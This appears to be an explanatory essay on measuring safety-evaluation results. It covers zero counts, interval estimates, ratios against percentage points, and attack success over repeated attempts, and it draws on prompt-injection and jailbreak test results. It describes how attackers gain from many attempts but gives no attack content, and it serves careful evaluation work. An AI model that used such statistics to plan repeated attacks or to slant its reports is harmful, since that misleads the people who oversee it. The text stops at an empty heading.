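On the same company's test of single-turn prompts about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1's harmful-output rate was 0.70 percent on the API and zero on claude.ai. The percent change is −100, but neither the log ratio nor the log odds ratio has a finite value. In Tao's terms, the measured result on claude.ai has infinitely many nines, although a test with no failures doesn't establish how many the system really has. Tao adds that a real system can have only finitely many, because there are no guarantees against failure in practice.

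The arithmetic-mean version is symmetric and bounded, and it still gives a result when one of the rates is zero. But every fall to zero scores −200 and every rise from zero scores +200, whatever the size of the change. If the rate falls from x to zero, the difference is −x and the average of the two rates is x/2, so x cancels out. A fall from 10 percent to zero therefore gets the same score as a fall from 0.001 percent to zero. On the API version of the child safety test, the rate rose from zero for the predecessor, Mythos 5, to 0.10 percent, which scores +200, as would a rise from zero to 100 percent.

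Every unit-free measure has the same problem when the new rate is zero. Such a measure depends only on the ratio of the new rate to the baseline, and that ratio is zero for every baseline, so the measure can't distinguish one baseline from another. A measure that gives a useful value at zero must therefore depend on the units.

Brauen, Erpf and Wasem (2020), in *On Absolute and Relative Change*, describe a family of measures that do this to varying degrees. Each member has a setting λ (lambda) and, unless λ is exactly 1, follows the formula

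(y^(1−λ) − x^(1−λ)) ÷ (1 − λ)

With λ = 0, this is the plain difference, which is in percentage points when the rates are in percent. As λ approaches 1, it approaches the log ratio. Every member of the family is symmetric and additive. At λ = ½, the measure is 2(√y − √x), which is finite even when either rate is zero. With rates in percent, the fall from 0.70 percent to zero on the self-harm test scores −1.67. A fall from 10 percent to zero scores −6.3, and one from 0.001 percent to zero scores −0.06, so the score depends on the baseline even when the final rate is zero.

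The square-root score has its own drawbacks. Writing the rates as fractions instead of percentages shrinks every score to a tenth of its size, and a score of −1.67 has no plain-language meaning. Brauen and colleagues recommend comparing scores with each other instead of interpreting one alone. Taking square roots doesn't add any evidence either. Applied to the counts of two and five successful attacks, the method gives −1.64, with a standard error of roughly 1.4. That result is 1.2 standard errors from zero, about the same as the 1.1 for the log ratio, and well within what chance could produce.

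The choice of λ can also change which safeguard looks better. Suppose one safeguard cuts a rate from 4 to 1 percent and another cuts a different rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. The first scores as the larger improvement with λ = 0 or λ = ½, but the second does with λ = 1. Brauen and colleagues write that the right λ depends heavily on the context, so an evaluator who used one of these measures would have to choose λ before seeing the results.

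## What can be said when one of the counts is zero?

When one of two counts is zero, analysts can usually put a limit on the change, but they can't give a single trustworthy figure for it. Percent change is undefined when the baseline is zero, and the log ratio has no finite value when either count is zero. Analysts often get around this by adding a small number to each count, but the result then depends heavily on the number they add.

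### A baseline of zero

On Anthropic's single-turn child safety test, run through the API without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5 scored 100 percent harmless and Fable 5.1 scored 99.90 percent, so the measured rate of harmful outputs rose from 0 to 0.10 percent. Fable 5's true rate could be small but positive, so the real rise could be small or nonexistent. "An infinite increase" would therefore be a poor description.

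The published margins of error don't help much. Fable 5.1's score is 99.90 percent plus or minus 0.15, a range of 99.75 to 100.05 percent, which extends past the maximum possible score of 100 percent. Fable 5's perfect score has no margin, as if its true rate were known exactly.

The simple interval in most textbooks, the Wald interval, produces both oddities. It takes the measured rate p and extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

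p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When p is zero, the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this wrongly suggests certainty. They also give the condition under which the interval extends below 0 or above 1. At 95 percent confidence, this happens whenever a test finds one to three harmful outputs, however many prompts it has.

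A larger test doesn't reliably fix the simple interval. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate, which should be 95 percent for a 95 percent interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5 percent, the coverage is 94.5 percent with 591 trials but 79.2 percent with 592. The drop comes from the roughly 15 percent of tests that find exactly one event, because their interval just reaches 0.5 percent with 591 trials and falls just short of it with 592.

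### Intervals that work at zero

The Wilson interval avoids the collapse because it includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, calculating the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the measured one. A candidate rate of 1 percent has a positive standard error even if the test found no events, so the interval always includes some positive rates. With zero events in n trials, it runs from zero to 3.84/(n + 3.84). *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in text from language models, includes an example with a perfect score on 180 prompts. The simple interval runs from 100 to 100 percent, and the Wilson interval runs from 97.9 to 100 percent.

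The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. At zero events, it includes every rate at which n trials would have at least a 2.5 percent chance of producing no events. Its upper limit is therefore about 3.7/n, or 2.0 percent for 180 prompts, close to Wilson's 2.1 percent.

Statisticians disagree about which interval is best. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wilson's coverage fell to 89 percent in an extreme case with 11 trials, while Clopper-Pearson's almost always exceeded 95 percent. It describes both as reasonable but favors a third method, Agresti-Coull.

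The choice between the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals hardly matters with zero events, but it matters more with one. Brown and colleagues mention sharp dips in Wilson's coverage very close to zero. If the true rate would produce 0.17 events per test on average, Wilson's coverage is only about 84 percent, because the interval for a test with one event starts above the true rate. That error overstates the risk, which is better than understating it. Still, for rare harms, the extra width of Clopper-Pearson seems worth accepting for dependable coverage.

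### The rule of three

Often the only question is how high the rate could be. A one-sided bound answers it by putting the whole 5 percent chance of error on the high side:

1. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5 percent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

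This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, stated it for samples of more than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from the same bound to calculate how many trials a clean safety result needs.

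*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits the best-known example, which comes from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent, a substance patients receive before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has caused none in 167 people. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one, so the lack of reactions is no evidence that the new agent is safer.

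The child safety result has the same weakness. Anthropic's table doesn't give the number of prompts, but if the margin of 0.15 percentage points is a simple 95 percent margin, it is consistent with roughly 1,700 independent prompts and two harmful outputs from Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 was tested on the same number, the upper bound on its rate is 0.18 percent, well above the 0.10 percent measured for Fable 5.1, so the newer model may be no worse.

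Using that bound as the missing baseline would be a mistake, because it would show a 43 percent reduction, from 0.18 to 0.10 percent, when the measured rate rose. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing interventions with the rule of three can mix methods and give incoherent assessments. Here, it would compare a pessimistic limit for one model with a best estimate for the other.

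A pessimistic figure also isn't cautious in every calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that the child had the disorder was 1.8 percent using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate and 5.3 percent using their own best estimate, so the "conservative" figure made the disorder look less likely. Using the measured false-positive rate of zero was much worse because it made the diagnosis certain.

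### A count of zero after a safeguard

In Anthropic's browser test, the count with safeguards is zero. Each of 110 environments contains a prompt injection, and an agent goes through each environment 10 times, for a total of 1,100 attempts. Without safeguards, 29 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

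"A 100 percent reduction" is arithmetically correct, but it suggests that auto mode stops every attack. The usual way to get a finite log ratio is to add a constant to both counts before dividing:

| Added to both counts | Rate ratio | Reduction | Log points | Factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ÷ 30 | 96.7% | −340 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 29.5 | 98.3% | −408 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 29.1 | 99.7% | −567 | 2.5 |
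| 0.01 | 0.01 ÷ 29.01 | 99.97% | −797 | 3.5 |

Every row uses the same test results, and only the analyst's choice of constant differs. That choice changes the percent reduction by about 3 points but more than doubles the log ratio, and ever smaller constants would increase the log ratio without limit. The log ratio exaggerates the effect of the choice because it spreads out reductions between 97 and 100 percent, a range in which the test has no events to tell one value from another.

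The constant also affects the uncertainty. With the standard error formula for the log ratio, adding 0.5 gives a 95 percent interval of 72 to 99.9 percent for the reduction. Adding 0.1 gives an interval that runs from a reduction of almost 100 percent to a 71 percent increase. An analyst could report either a clear improvement or an inconclusive result from the same counts, 29 and 0.

When the baseline count is zero, the percent change depends even more on the constant added to both counts. If Fable 5.1 produced two harmful outputs on the child safety test and Fable 5 produced none, adding 1, 0.5 or 0.1 would give a rise of 200, 400 or 2,000 percent.

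### Why log(1 + rate) doesn't help

Another popular fix is to use log(1 + rate), which is zero when the rate is zero. It looks less arbitrary because the constant is always 1. But the result depends on the unit, as the browser test shows:

| Unit | Rate before auto mode | Change in ln(1 + rate) | Reduction if read as a log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 0.0264 | −0.03 | 2.6% |
| Percent | 2.64 | −1.29 | 72.5% |
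| Per 1,000 | 26.4 | −3.31 | 96.3% |
| Per 100,000 | 2,636 | −7.88 | 99.96% |

Adding 1 to both rates still adds a constant to both counts, and the size of that constant depends on the unit. With 1,100 attempts, it is 11 successes if the rates are in percent and 1,100 successes if they are written as fractions.

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, proved that the same problem affects any continuous, increasing function that has a value at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large numbers. Economists often average such a function over a group that includes people with zero earnings, for example. If a treatment changes the share of people at zero, the estimated average effect can take any size, depending only on the unit of measurement. This is because a change from zero to a positive number has no percentage size, so the size the function assigns to it depends on the unit.

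Chen and Roth found 17 papers in the *American Economic Review* since 2018 that used one such function, the inverse hyperbolic sine, and could replicate 10. Multiplying the outcome by 100, like switching from dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100 percent in five of those 10. In the three papers where it changed by less than 10 percent, the treatment had almost no effect on the share of zeros.

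Safety evaluators would have the same problem if they averaged log(1 + rate) over policy areas or attack scenarios. By Chen and Roth's approximation, making the unit smaller by a large factor shifts the measured change in the average by the log of that factor times the change in the share of nonzero cases. Auto mode reduced successful attacks to zero in 10 of the 110 browser scenarios. Making the unit 100 times smaller would shift the measured change by about 0.42, or 42 log points, with no difference in security.

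One of their alternatives is to average the outcomes and then express the change as a percentage of the average baseline. For a safety test with equal numbers of trials in each category, that means adding up the harmful outputs across categories before dividing. This works well when a few categories have zeros but the total doesn't. It doesn't help when the total is zero, and for the browser test it gives −100 percent again.

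### A bound on the reduction

The 29 successes do support a limit on how small the reduction could be. The reasoning extends the coin-toss test for Fable 5.1's two successes against Opus 5's five on the computer-use test. Suppose that auto mode multiplies the attack success rate by r:

1. Both runs had 1,100 attempts, so any success has a chance of 1/(1 + r) of occurring in the run without auto mode.
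2. If successes are independent, the chance that all 29 occur there is (1/(1 + r))²⁹.
3. This chance is 5 percent when 1 + r is the 29th root of 20, or 1.109. Any r above 0.109 would make the result less likely than that.

At one-sided 95 percent confidence, the reduction is therefore at least 89 percent. No added constant is involved. The same method works for the other models that Anthropic tested:

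| Model | Successes without safeguards | Successes with auto mode | Measured reduction | One-sided 95 percent bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | about 66 | 1 | 98.5% | at least 93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 29 | 0 | 100% | at least 89% |
| Opus 5 | 23 | 0 | 100% | at least 86% |
| Sonnet 5 | about 3 | 0 | 100% | at most a 71% increase |

Fable 5's result supports the strongest claim because its baseline has the most successful attacks, even though it is the only model with a successful attack in auto mode. Sonnet 5 has no successful attacks in auto mode, but its baseline has only three, so its counts alone can't rule out an increase. It would be strange if auto mode made Sonnet 5 less secure, and the other models' results make that even less plausible.

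These bounds assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Fable 5.1's 29 successes came from 10 scenarios, and an attack that works once in a scenario probably has a good chance of working there again. If we count each affected scenario once, the 10th root of 20 replaces the 29th root and the bound drops from 89 to 65 percent, which is the safer figure to quote. There is still little doubt that auto mode helped, because if it had no effect, the chance of all 10 affected scenarios being in the unprotected run would be 1 in 1,024.

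The 65 percent bound applies only to this set of attacks, which Anthropic generated by testing against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who adapted to auto mode might succeed more often. The bound also describes the whole system, including the fallback models, through which 21 of the 29 successes came. A claim about Fable 5.1 alone would rest on the other 8, and the bound would be about 55 percent even if those 8 were independent.

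The same calculation also works when the baseline count is zero. If the child safety test found two harmful outputs from Fable 5.1 and none from Fable 5, the lower bound on the ratio of Fable 5.1's rate to Fable 5's is 0.29. Fable 5.1's true rate could therefore be less than a third of Fable 5's, so the test doesn't show a deterioration.

Data with a zero baseline can still show an increase. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested jailbreak defenses on six downloadable models. Without a defense, four of the six refused all 100 single-turn attacks, so percent change is undefined for those models whatever happens under a defense. One of the four, a DeepSeek model, complied with 11 of the 100 attacks under a defense called Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter over what remains. The lower bound on the rate ratio for this result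 is about 3.2. This was the largest rise among 20 pairings of a zero-baseline model with a defense, so luck may have contributed. But if the defense had no effect, all 11 successes would occur under the defense only about once in 2,000 tries.

### Adding a prior

A Bayesian estimate can produce a single number from a zero count if the analyst first states a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rates that seemed plausible before the test. A common prior for a rate is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which carries as much information as having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *x* events in *n* new trials, the mean of the updated distribution is (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

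If the prior is weak and x is zero, this is close to a/n, so a plays the same role as an added constant. The difference is that the analyst has to say what was assumed, and gets a full distribution of plausible rates instead of one adjusted ratio. For the browser test, using the same prior for both runs and treating attempts as independent:

| Setting (a = b) | Average estimate of the success rate with auto mode | Reduction exceeds this with 95 percent probability |
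|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091% | about 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.045% | about 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.009% | about 98% |

The last column is easier to interpret than a confidence bound because it gives the probability that the reduction is at least that large. But that probability holds only for someone who accepts the prior. The settings 1 and 0.5 are both standard for an analyst who wants to assume as little as possible, yet they give estimated success rates that differ by a factor of two. Winkler and colleagues conclude that supposedly neutral priors aren't neutral when the count is zero. Both settings also put half of their probability on rates above 50 percent, which makes little sense for a rare event.

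They recommend a prior based on what is known. For the new contrast agent, they centered it on the old agent's risk of 0.15 percent and gave the new risk a 95 percent chance of being below 0.75 percent. This prior is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 earlier patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average estimate of the risk is 0.022 percent and the 95 percent upper limit is 0.11 percent, compared with 1.8 percent from the rule of three.

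Most of that gain in precision comes from the prior. A reaction in the next patient would raise the estimate to 0.53 percent, about 25 times as high. A developer with a similarly optimistic prior about its own safeguard could estimate a very low rate from a small test that found no harmful outputs. Publishing the prior, along with the result under a less favorable one, would let readers see how much of the estimate came from the test.

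## Are percentage points safer?

Percentage points are safer in one respect, because subtracting one rate from another still works when the rates are near zero. But a result based on a few events is just as uncertain in percentage points, and large proportional improvements at low rates look trivial. Readers also can't tell much about harm from a difference in points until they know how many attempts or conversations it applies to.

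### What a plain difference does well

A percentage-point difference is always defined, even when the baseline rate is zero. On Anthropic's child safety test, the measured harmful-output rate went from zero to 0.10 percent. That is a rise of 0.10 percentage points, but the percent change is undefined.

A small baseline can't inflate a percentage-point difference either. In a test with 2,800 attempts, one extra successful attack always adds 0.036 points, whether the baseline has five successes or 500.

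Percentage-point differences also average correctly, because equal rises and falls cancel out. Their size is the same whether an evaluator counts safe or harmful outputs.

The most useful property of a percentage-point difference is that it converts directly into a number of events. A fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer harmful output per 1,000 trials, or 1,000 fewer per million. A reader who knows only that the rate fell by 80 percent can't work out how many harmful outputs were avoided.

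### The error in a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual method for comparing two models' scores. For two independent measurements, the squared standard errors add up, so for rates p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ trials:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

In the computer-use test, five of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and two of 2,800 against Fable 5.1. The fall is 0.107 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.094 points and a 95 percent interval from a rise of 0.08 points to a fall of 0.29.

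That looks much more precise than the interval for the percent change, which ran from a 92 percent fall to a 106 percent rise. It looks that way because a percentage point is large compared with these failure rates. One point is one attempt in 100, and both systems failed in fewer than one attempt in 500, so any plausible difference between them must be a small fraction of a point. Over 10 million attempts of the same kind, the interval runs from about 7,800 more successful attacks to about 29,200 fewer.

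Using percentage points does not strengthen the evidence. The difference is 1.13 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.10 for the log ratio. When events are rare and both tests have n trials, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(x₁ + x₂)/n, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of successes. Here, the fall is 3 successes, with a 95% margin of error of 5.2.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 2,800 attempts as independent when they came from only 14 scenarios. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for trials in the same group tending to succeed or fail together. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one.

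The method needs only the counts per scenario. All five successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, and the two against Fable 5.1 came from two different ones. The clustered standard error is 0.14 points if the Opus 5 scenario was also one of Fable 5.1's two, and 0.18 points if it wasn't. With the larger value, the interval over 10 million attempts widens to between 25,000 more successful attacks and 47,000 fewer. Fourteen scenarios are too few for the clustered error to be very reliable.

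The formula also has the Wald interval's flaw of treating a rate as exactly zero when the count is zero. In the browser test, auto mode cut the attack success rate from 2.64 percent to zero. If attempts are independent, the interval for the fall is 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points. The flaw has little effect here because the rule of three puts the final rate below about 0.27 percent. It would matter on the child safety test, where the upper bound on the baseline was larger than the measured rise.

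### When a tenth of a point is most of the risk

A fall in the rate of harmful outputs from 0.1 to 0.01 percent is only 0.09 percentage points, but it prevents nine out of ten harmful outputs. A fall from 40 to 39.91 percent is also 0.09 points and prevents about one in 440. Someone comparing safeguards by points alone would rate the two as equal.

A safeguard cannot lower a rate by more percentage points than the baseline rate. If the baseline is 0.1 percent, even a perfect safeguard lowers it by only 0.1 points, which is less than many tests can distinguish from chance. Percentage points therefore make all progress look negligible on tests where the baseline is already near zero, including progress that matters at scale.

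Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced a similar choice in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where they scored forecasts of how likely a model's worst prompts were to produce harmful behavior. They reported both absolute error and error in the logarithm of the probability, because absolute error captures misses at high probabilities and log error captures misses at low ones. For example, a forecast of 0.001 percent for a true probability of 0.1 percent is off by less than 0.1 percentage points but is a hundred times too low.

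### From a rate to a number of harmful outputs

How much a small difference matters depends on exposure, meaning how often the system meets the kind of input that the test contains. The expected number of harmful outputs is a product:

number of conversations × share that are risky × failure rate in risky conversations

In an invented example, two products each handle 50 million conversations a day, and the same safeguard cuts the failure rate in risky conversations from 0.5 to 0.1 percent in both. Risky conversations are a hundred times as common in the first product.

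| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky share of conversations | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Risky conversations per day | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful outputs per day, before | 500 | 5 |
| Harmful outputs per day, after | 100 | 1 |
| Harmful outputs avoided per day | 400 | 4 |
| Conversations per harmful output avoided | 125,000 | 12.5 million |

The safeguard reduces the rate of harmful outputs by 80 percent, or 0.4 points, in both products, so readers cannot tell from either figure that it prevents a hundred times as much harm in Product A. A common mistake would be to multiply the 0.4 points by all 50 million conversations, which gives 200,000 harmful outputs avoided per day. That is 500 times the true number for Product A and 50,000 times that for Product B.

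The last row is similar to what medical researchers call the number needed to treat. It is 1 divided by the fall in the rate across all conversations. If we count only risky conversations, the figure is 250 for both products.

The number of attempts per avoided attack is useful when a safeguard has a cost per conversation, but it is unstable when the difference between the rates is close to zero. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the measured fall is equivalent to one successful attack avoided per 933 attempts. At the limits of the simple 95 percent interval, it would be one avoided per 342 attempts or one added per 1,284.

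At deployment scale, even tiny rates produce harmful outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which averages one harmful output a day. In a footnote, they equate this average with the chance of at least one harmful output in a day, but that chance is about 63 percent, because some days would have several and others none.

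Public attack competitions come close to this scale. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 participants against 26 models. Of those attempts, 157,308 (2.8 percent) succeeded. Lowering the rate by 0.1 percentage points would have prevented about 5,700 successes.

Multiplying a rate by a volume works well within a competition like this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier competition with about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

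The same rate may not apply to real use. In that competition, attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world attack frequencies. Forecasting actual harm also requires knowing how many attacks a product faces, which can't be learned from a test.

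### What happens when an attacker tries again

The rates so far are per attempt, but an attacker often needs only one success. The relevant rate is then the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* to show that a 1 percent chance per attempt becomes about 60 percent over 90 attempts.

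Suppose a safeguard cuts the success rate per attempt from 1 to 0.1 percent:

| Attempts | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Reduction | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 90% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 85% | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 37% | 36.8 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.005 |

While k × p is small, the chance of at least one success is close to k × p. Both rates then grow in proportion to k, so their ratio barely changes while the gap in points widens. The gap peaks at about 70 points near 255 attempts, then shrinks as the unprotected rate levels off near 100 percent and the protected rate keeps rising. The safeguard therefore makes almost no difference to whether an attacker with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds.

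The safeguard still makes the attack take more work. Reaching a 50 percent chance of success takes about 69 attempts without the safeguard and 693 with it. The number of attempts rises by the same factor of ten for any other target chance, so the ratio of the per-attempt success rates measures how much more work the attacker has to do. The extra attempts can be decisive if each one costs money or risks detection.

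Comparisons also have to allow both sides the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which one jailbreak method had an 89 percent success rate and a rival had 31 percent. The first method got 392 answers to each request, while the rival got one. With 392 tries, even a 1 percent chance per answer produces at least one success 98 percent of the time, so the 58-point gap can't show which method is better.

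### When some prompts are weaker than others

The formula assumes that p is the same for every prompt or scenario, which is rarely true in real tests. If each of 100 scenarios has a 1 percent chance of failing per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If one scenario always fails and the other 99 never do, the average rate per attempt is still 1 percent, but the attacker will break only one scenario, however many attempts they make.

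Actual results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. Starting from 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation by giving each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. For large N, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the model and the grader. Because α can differ between two attacks, the one with the lower success rate at one attempt can have the higher rate after more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small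 random changes to the prompt had the lower success rate at one attempt but the higher rate by 15 attempts. When the order reverses like this, both the difference in percentage points and the log ratio change sign.

Ratios can also move away from 1 as attempts increase, which cannot happen under the simple formula. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests and Phi-4 to 1.0 percent. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1 percent. The gap grew from 0.6 to 46.9 percentage points, and the ratio of Phi-4's rate to Llama's fell from about 0.6 to 0.37. The first ratio is based on only five requests for Llama and three for Phi-4, so the single-answer test was unlikely to show how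 different the models were. Some of the later harmful answers may be grading errors, since false alarms also accumulate over 10,000 answers.

A measured rate of zero can hide the same problem. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests once, their stricter grader found no harmful answers. When they asked each request 100 times, that grader counted at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

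### Gray Swan's results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 has a real example of how points and ratios behave at low rates. Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark contains 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, chosen because they worked against many models. The card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts:

| Attempts | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Points below Opus 5 | Ratio to Opus 5 | Points below Fable 5 | Ratio to Fable 5 |
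|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 2.9 | 0.19 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 3.8 | 0.21 | 5.5 | 0.15 |

As the number of attempts rises from 1 to 15, Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 grows nearly thirteenfold, from 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points. The percent reduction stays much steadier, at 75 percent for 1 attempt, 81 percent for an intermediate count and 79 percent for 15. Even that small variation could come from rounding, because rates printed as 0.1 and 0.4 percent are compatible with any reduction from 57 to 89 percent.

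A developer could therefore report the 15-attempt result to make an improvement in percentage points look large, or the single-attempt result to make a regression look small. Readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret either result.

The larger percentages at 15 attempts may not rest on more evidence. The card mentions only five successful attacks against Fable 5.1. If Gray Swan calculated all three rates from the same runs, the ratio at 15 attempts has less rounding error but about the same sampling error as the ratio at one attempt.

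Percentage-point differences also depend more than ratios do on how difficult the test is. On the version of the benchmark that Anthropic used in July, the attack success rate at 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 2.8 percent for Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests included the fallback to older models. The gap between the two models more than doubled, from 0.8 to 1.7 points, while the ratio of Opus 5's rate to Fable 5's hardly changed, from 0.71 to 0.74.

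### Which measure carries over to real use

If a relative reduction measured on a test also holds in deployment, a developer can multiply it by the real baseline rate and the real exposure to estimate the harm avoided. A percentage-point reduction can't carry over in the same way, because a real rate of 0.01 percent can't fall by 7 points.

The coding results in Anthropic's card give a partial test of whether ratios do carry over. These are the attack success rates for both versions of Shade, without and then with the probes, when the models used extended thinking:

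| Model | Older attacker | Reduction | Points | Stronger attacker | Reduction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% to 2.05% | 78% | 7.2 | 56.87% to 12.80% | 77% | 44.1 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% to 0.39% | 85% | 2.3 | 90.93% to 18.21% | 80% | 72.7 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% to 2.42% | 75% | 7.3 | 86.87% to 34.09% | 61% | 52.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% to 0.09% | 70% | 0.2 | 19.47% to 15.76% | 19% | 3.7 |

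For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the percent reduction is nearly the same with either attacker, but the reduction in percentage points is 6 and 32 times as large, respectively, with the stronger one. The percent reduction varies more for Fable 5, and for Sonnet 5 it falls from 70 to 19 percent. Sonnet 5's older result is also the least certain, since it is based on about 24 successes without probes and 7 with them. A ratio is therefore better for estimating the effect in a new setting, but this assumes that the ratio stays similar, which the developer should check against attacks like the ones it expects.

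The choice between the measures depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding where to deploy a safeguard first should use percentage points together with the number of attacks each model faces. If Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each faced a million attacks like those of the older Shade, the probes would stop about 72,000 attacks on Fable 5.1 and 23,000 on Opus 5 that would otherwise have succeeded. Someone asking what share of otherwise successful attacks the probes stop should use the ratio, which gives 78 percent for Fable 5.1 and 85 percent for Opus 5.

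## Why can one change yield several different percentage reductions?

The size of a percentage reduction depends on the baseline model, the prompts, the grader and the unit of counting, as well as on the change itself. Two measurements of the same update can therefore differ widely even when both have little sampling error. For example, OpenAI measured its October 2025 update of ChatGPT in three ways and published a percentage for each.

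### Three measurements of one update

The update gave ChatGPT a default model that OpenAI had trained to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three areas: self-harm and suicide, emotional reliance on AI, and severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania. For each area, OpenAI estimated how much less often undesired responses occurred in real conversations (production traffic). Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated responses to difficult conversations, and OpenAI ran an automated test on more than 1,000 such conversations.

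OpenAI gives the automated results as the share of responses that comply with its guidelines. For mental health, this share rose from 27 to 92 percent, so failures fell from 73 to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent. Here are all the reductions:

| | Production traffic | Expert review | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | GPT-5 of August 15 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of August 15 |
| Mental health | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 89% (failures from 73% to 8%) |
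| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

OpenAI's headline claim of a 65 to 80 percent reduction comes from the production column. Using the other columns, it could have claimed a reduction as low as 39 percent or as high as 94 percent. No single factor converts one column into another, because the experts saw the largest improvement in self-harm and suicide, where the automated test showed the smallest.

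### A different baseline model

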